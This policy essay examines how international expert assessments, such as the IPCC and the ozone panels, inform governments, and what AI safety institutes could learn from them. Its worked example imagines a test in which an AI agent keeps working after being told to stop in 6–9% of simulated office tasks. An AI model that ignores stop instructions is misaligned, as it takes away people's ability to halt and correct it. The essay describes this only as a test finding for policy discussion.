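Cash and colleagues concluded from cases like these that an assessment needs at least a minimum of all three qualities. For example, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that the treaty's members were not asking. Raising one quality can also lower another, as when officials help choose the questions and outsiders then suspect that politics has biased the answers. The researchers admitted that they had no formula for balancing the qualities. Cash and others published the main conclusion the next year in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). That paper drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists warn officials about eruptions.

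There is a lot of evidence here, but it is less independent than it looks, because Clark and Cash worked on both studies and the Great Plains aquifer appears in both. The 2006 book was also meant to explore ideas about influence, not to test them. A bigger problem is that the criteria are easy to apply after the event. They describe what users think of an assessment, so anyone who sees a government ignore a report can conclude that the government must have found it irrelevant or unfair. For a proper test, an AI institute could run a cheap survey asking delegations to rate a report before a summit, then check which findings they used.

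### When governments listen

The political scientist Peter Haas, whose studies of marine pollution and the ozone layer influenced this research, explained why governments listen to experts. A crisis or a discovery such as the ozone hole leaves politicians unsure what is happening and what their own interests are, so they turn to international networks of scientists who can explain the causes and the options. Haas argued that these networks have more influence if the experts reach agreement independently before they take it to governments.

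Many scholars of international relations are more sceptical. According to Clark and colleagues, these scholars think governments discount information from other countries because they assume it is produced to gain an advantage. Chinese officials would have had good reason to read the American centre's first DeepSeek announcement that way.

*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) compares six sets of international rules, on whaling, climate, ozone, biodiversity, acid rain and the North Sea. It concludes that the design of an expert committee matters but is seldom decisive. Governments are less likely to follow advice when political conflict is intense and the science is uncertain, and conflict matters more than uncertainty. For instance, scientists broadly agree on how serious the loss of biodiversity is, but it has continued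 since governments signed a treaty to stop it. Britain called the evidence on acid rain and North Sea pollution inconclusive while the science was still disputed, and cooperation on both improved as scientific agreement grew.

Andresen and colleagues judge effectiveness mainly by whether the problem got better. This is a harsh test of a scientific committee, because climate scientists can't fairly be blamed for every rise in emissions. But the ozone treaty supports their conclusion even by a gentler test, because governments acted much more slowly on methyl bromide than on CFCs, although the same kind of panel advised them on both. Two chapters in the Harvard-led project's own book also support it, attributing the growing influence of climate and acid rain assessments largely to changes in the political context.

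AI has both features that Andresen and colleagues found unhelpful. The leading countries are rivals, and experts disagree about the largest risks. Institutes should therefore expect modest results even from a very good procedure.

### Do scientists err towards caution?

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists tend to understate future change, although critics often accuse them of alarmism. The paper reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what had since happened, and drew on interviews with scientists who worked on ozone and on the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year.

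"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" argues that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one because they value restraint. Experience can reinforce the habit. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

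Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report's writers could not agree on how to estimate future changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, so they left those changes out of the range and disclosed the omission. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Maria Ressa described a similar effect on the UN's AI panel.

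There are good objections to this argument. The studies of past projections were few and used much of the same data. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming. In 2007 the IPCC judged that humans had more likely than not contributed to a trend towards stronger hurricanes, but in a later report it had only low confidence in that link. Some of the low estimates could be due to timing rather than bias. New research on the ice sheets missed the deadline for the 2007 report, and several of the report's authors told the interviewers they had made the best judgement possible at the time. A general rule that scientists understate dangers would also be risky, because readers could then raise any estimate without new evidence.

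Brysse and colleagues make a reasonable case that committees tend to leave out what they cannot agree on, but a weaker case that they do so because they dislike drama. For AI, delay is the more obvious source of low estimates, as Bengio's team found when one of its figures went out of date before publication. There are also pressures to exaggerate, such as an institute's interest in a larger budget. Readers therefore can't assume that AI findings err in a particular direction. They would benefit more from knowing the date of the evidence and what the authors left out.

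### Other expert bodies

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the United Nations University, draws lessons from older panels. Its example of a stable panel is the UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, which reviews the evidence on exposure and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The committee has secure funding from the UN's regular budget, but only 31 countries are members and it can be slow to take up new subjects. A group of 15 to 20 experts on marine pollution can meet quickly about a new threat, but its advice has to pass through several UN agencies.

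Velasco and colleagues conclude that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility", but one of their own examples casts doubt on "consistently". More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008. It had no regulatory power, yet the United States, Canada and Australia rejected its conclusions, which criticised industrial farming. Velasco also heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, which helped to review candidates for the UN's AI panel, so she is not a neutral judge of that panel's design, which the brief approves of. The radiation committee is still a useful precedent, because it shows that an expert body can last for seven decades without writing rules itself.

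### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who asks | Who writes | Who can change the text | When it appears | Who endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Member governments | Scientists, mostly nominated by governments | Governments by consensus; authors can refuse unsupported changes | Every five to seven years, on dates that governments negotiate | Governments approve every line |
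| GEO-7 | Governments, through the UN | Experts convened by UNEP | Governments, for the summary they failed to agree; authors, for the published one | At the UN Environment Assembly | UNEP and the authors |
| Ozone panels | Parties to the treaty | Expert panels | The experts | At least every four years, with yearly updates | No government; the parties negotiate a separate decision |
| International AI Safety Report | Countries at the Bletchley summit | Writers chosen by the chair | The chair, after comments | Within two weeks before a summit | No formal procedure |
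| UN panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | The members | Yearly, for the Global Dialogue | No government |
| Joint tests | Members of the Network | Participating institutes | Participating institutes | At summits and Network meetings | The Network |
| UK institute | British government | Institute staff | The institute; any role for ministers is not public | Often just before a meeting | British ministers, when they cite it |
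| US centre | US government | The centre's staff | The centre and its parent department | No fixed date | The commerce secretary, in 2025 |

The table helps explain a common trade-off. Governments' approval is more meaningful when they can change the text, but then any one of them can delay or block it. If they can't change it, the experts can publish on time, but nobody has promised to use the result. People often miss this difference. For example, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) credits the safety report with "the endorsement of 30 nations", although their role was to nominate advisers to it.

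The ozone panels largely avoid the trade-off because governments ask the questions and meet to discuss the answers. None of the five AI cases has an equivalent arrangement, so ministers can praise or ignore a finding without having to say what they will do about it. This difference seems more important than who writes the assessment, although eight cases are too few to prove it, and the ozone treaty also benefited from cheap substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

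The three criteria describe several of the failures well. The joint tests were fairly open about their methods, but it was not clear what decision they would inform. The American centre's 2025 announcement suited American officials but was unlikely to seem fair in Beijing. The criteria describe China's response to the illegal CFC-11 emissions less well. Beijing acted after foreign scientists and campaigners published evidence through a process that it had no part in and had little reason to think fair. Public embarrassment can apparently make up for some lack of legitimacy, at least when the measurements are strong and the fix is cheap.

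### One finding, four procedures

To see how much the procedure matters, suppose an institute finishes a test of an AI agent on 1 March 2027, before a summit that opens on 21 June. The institute gave the agent 400 simulated office tasks and, halfway through each one, told it to stop. The agent carried on in 36 runs, or 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 12%. In 12 of the 36, a fault in the test software may have kept the instruction from reaching the agent. Without those 12 runs, the rate is 24 out of 388, or about 6%.

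| Procedure | Published | What a minister reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Late May 2027 | The agent failed to stop in 6% to 9% of runs, depending on how one treats 12 runs with a possible fault. One member would leave them out. |
| Report led by a chair | 8 June 2027 | Some agents have carried on after an instruction to stop in laboratory tests. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown. |
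| National institute | 14 June 2027 | A leading AI agent ignored instructions to stop in 9% of our tests. |
| IPCC | Spring 2029 | In simulated settings, AI agents have usually obeyed instructions to stop, but some have not in a minority of cases (medium confidence). |

In this example, the institute could publish in April, but its ministry waits until the week before the summit, as the British government did in 2023. A press officer leaves out the warning about the 12 doubtful runs. The published sentence gets attention, but the developer points out the omission within hours, and delegates spend the summit arguing about that.

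The chair's writers treat the test as one study among several. They explain its flaw in a chapter, but the number doesn't reach the summary. The summary is true and hard to attack, but a minister could not do much with it.

The ozone version is the most informative, but it depends on governments having asked in 2026 whether agents stop when told to. Otherwise, the panel could mention the test in a yearly update, and governments might request a full answer in November 2027 and get it in 2028. Even with the earlier request, governments would not decide what to do until after the summit.

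Under the IPCC's procedure, the study waits for a report that is already in draft. At the approval session, the developer's home government asks for the words "in simulated settings". Another delegation wants to add that the agent usually obeyed, which is true. A third objects to a percentage that describes a single company's product, so the figure moves to a footnote. Each change is defensible, but together they make the finding sound much less worrying. By then the developer has probably replaced the agent several times. But every government has agreed that some agents do not stop when told to, and would find it awkward to deny this in a negotiation.

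Slow procedures therefore suit general findings that will outlast any one model, such as which kinds of test are reliable. A failure rate for a particular agent needs to be published quickly, so an institute could publish it directly and leave the general finding to Bengio's report or the UN panel.

### Dates and test plans

An institute could fix its publication dates without asking any other government. If it published on the first Tuesday of every quarter, nobody could accuse ministers of choosing the week, and an issue with no alarming results would be news too. Some findings would miss a summit by a few weeks, though. Ordinary results would not age much between issues, but an urgent danger could not wait, so the institute would need an exception. It should write down in advance what counts as urgent, so that the exception doesn't cover every convenient finding.

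Some results have to stay secret for a while because they describe a weakness that attackers could use. The institute could still publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the finished report, on the scheduled date. Once the developer had fixed the weakness, the institute would release the report, and anyone could recompute the code. If somebody had changed even one word, the codes would not match. This would not help with a report that stays secret permanently, and it would not show that the findings were right.

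Registering test plans in advance addresses a different suspicion, that an institute runs many tests and publishes the ones it likes. Suppose it runs 20 independent comparisons between two equally safe models, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If an institute runs 20 comparisons and publishes only the alarming one, readers cannot tell that the other 19 showed nothing. If it had registered all 20 beforehand, readers could see which were missing. The American centre took a step in this direction by choosing its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4's scores, but outsiders had to take its word for the order.

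A detailed public plan would let developers train their models for the test. The institute could publish only the subject and date of each test and file the full plan with a partner institute or an auditor. Even the subject may be sensitive if it reveals what a security agency fears. Registration suits fixed experiments better than red-teaming, where testers follow up whatever looks promising. Testers could register how long they will try and what would count as success, then label everything else as exploratory. New models may make a six-month-old plan obsolete, so the register should allow changes that are dated and explained.

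### Comments, dissent and separate texts

Governments could publish their comments on drafts, along with the authors' replies. Crippa and Bayer could study home advantage at the IPCC only because such records exist, whereas outsiders cannot tell what changes the United States wanted in the 2026 safety report. Publication would discourage crude pressure, but it might also move the pressure to telephone calls or tempt officials to write comments for an audience at home. Releasing the comments after the report comes out would reduce that temptation.

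Keeping governments away from drafts altogether has its own drawback. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, her advice for a new body on drug-resistant infections, Hughes argues that officials learn the science by reviewing it and start to feel that the result is theirs. Haas would worry that they also distort the science. Making their comments public lets officials take part while leaving a record that others can check. For national institutes, developers' comments matter at least as much as ministers' comments. Companies will want to remove trade secrets and details of attacks, and the institute could state how many passages it withheld and at whose request.

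Recording dissent would help counter the caution that Brysse and colleagues describe. A committee that can't agree on an extreme possibility often leaves it out, and a signed minority view keeps it in the report. But as the methyl bromide committee found, each side can quote the view it prefers, and a developer's ally could use a footnote to make a settled point look open. Dissenters should have to give their evidence, and the report should include the number of people who share their view. Staff of a national institute may hesitate to contradict their directors in public, so a second institute could write the response instead. Recording dissent is also faster than seeking consensus, which is useful when evidence goes out of date quickly.

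The last option is for the institute to publish its findings without a quotation from a minister, and for the government to publish its position separately. This would have made the American centre's DeepSeek results easier to use abroad. But the findings would get less attention, because journalists and ministers will read the political text first and perhaps nothing else. The separation is also hard to make convincing when the same ministry employs both sets of writers. Bommasani proposes moving some of the scientific argument to NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Researchers could settle technical disputes there more freely than diplomats could, but companies fund much of the conference and send many of its participants, and nobody could examine secret results there.

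Separate texts work best when governments also have to reply. The ozone treaty obliges its parties to reassess their controls, and states at an AI summit could promise to answer an institute's main findings in writing within, say, 90 days. Governments would dislike this, and many answers would be bland, but readers could at least see which findings a government had avoided.

Any shared report would still need an organisation to run it. Pouget and colleagues suggest an independent yearly report on the risks of advanced AI alongside a broader UN process, and consider the network of institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible hosts. The network has the people who know the tests best, but it is the hardest of the three to present as neutral because its members are parts of governments and neither China nor India belongs to it. A scientific host would need the institutes'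 data, including some they cannot publish, and would have to persuade readers to trust results that only a few of its reviewers had seen.
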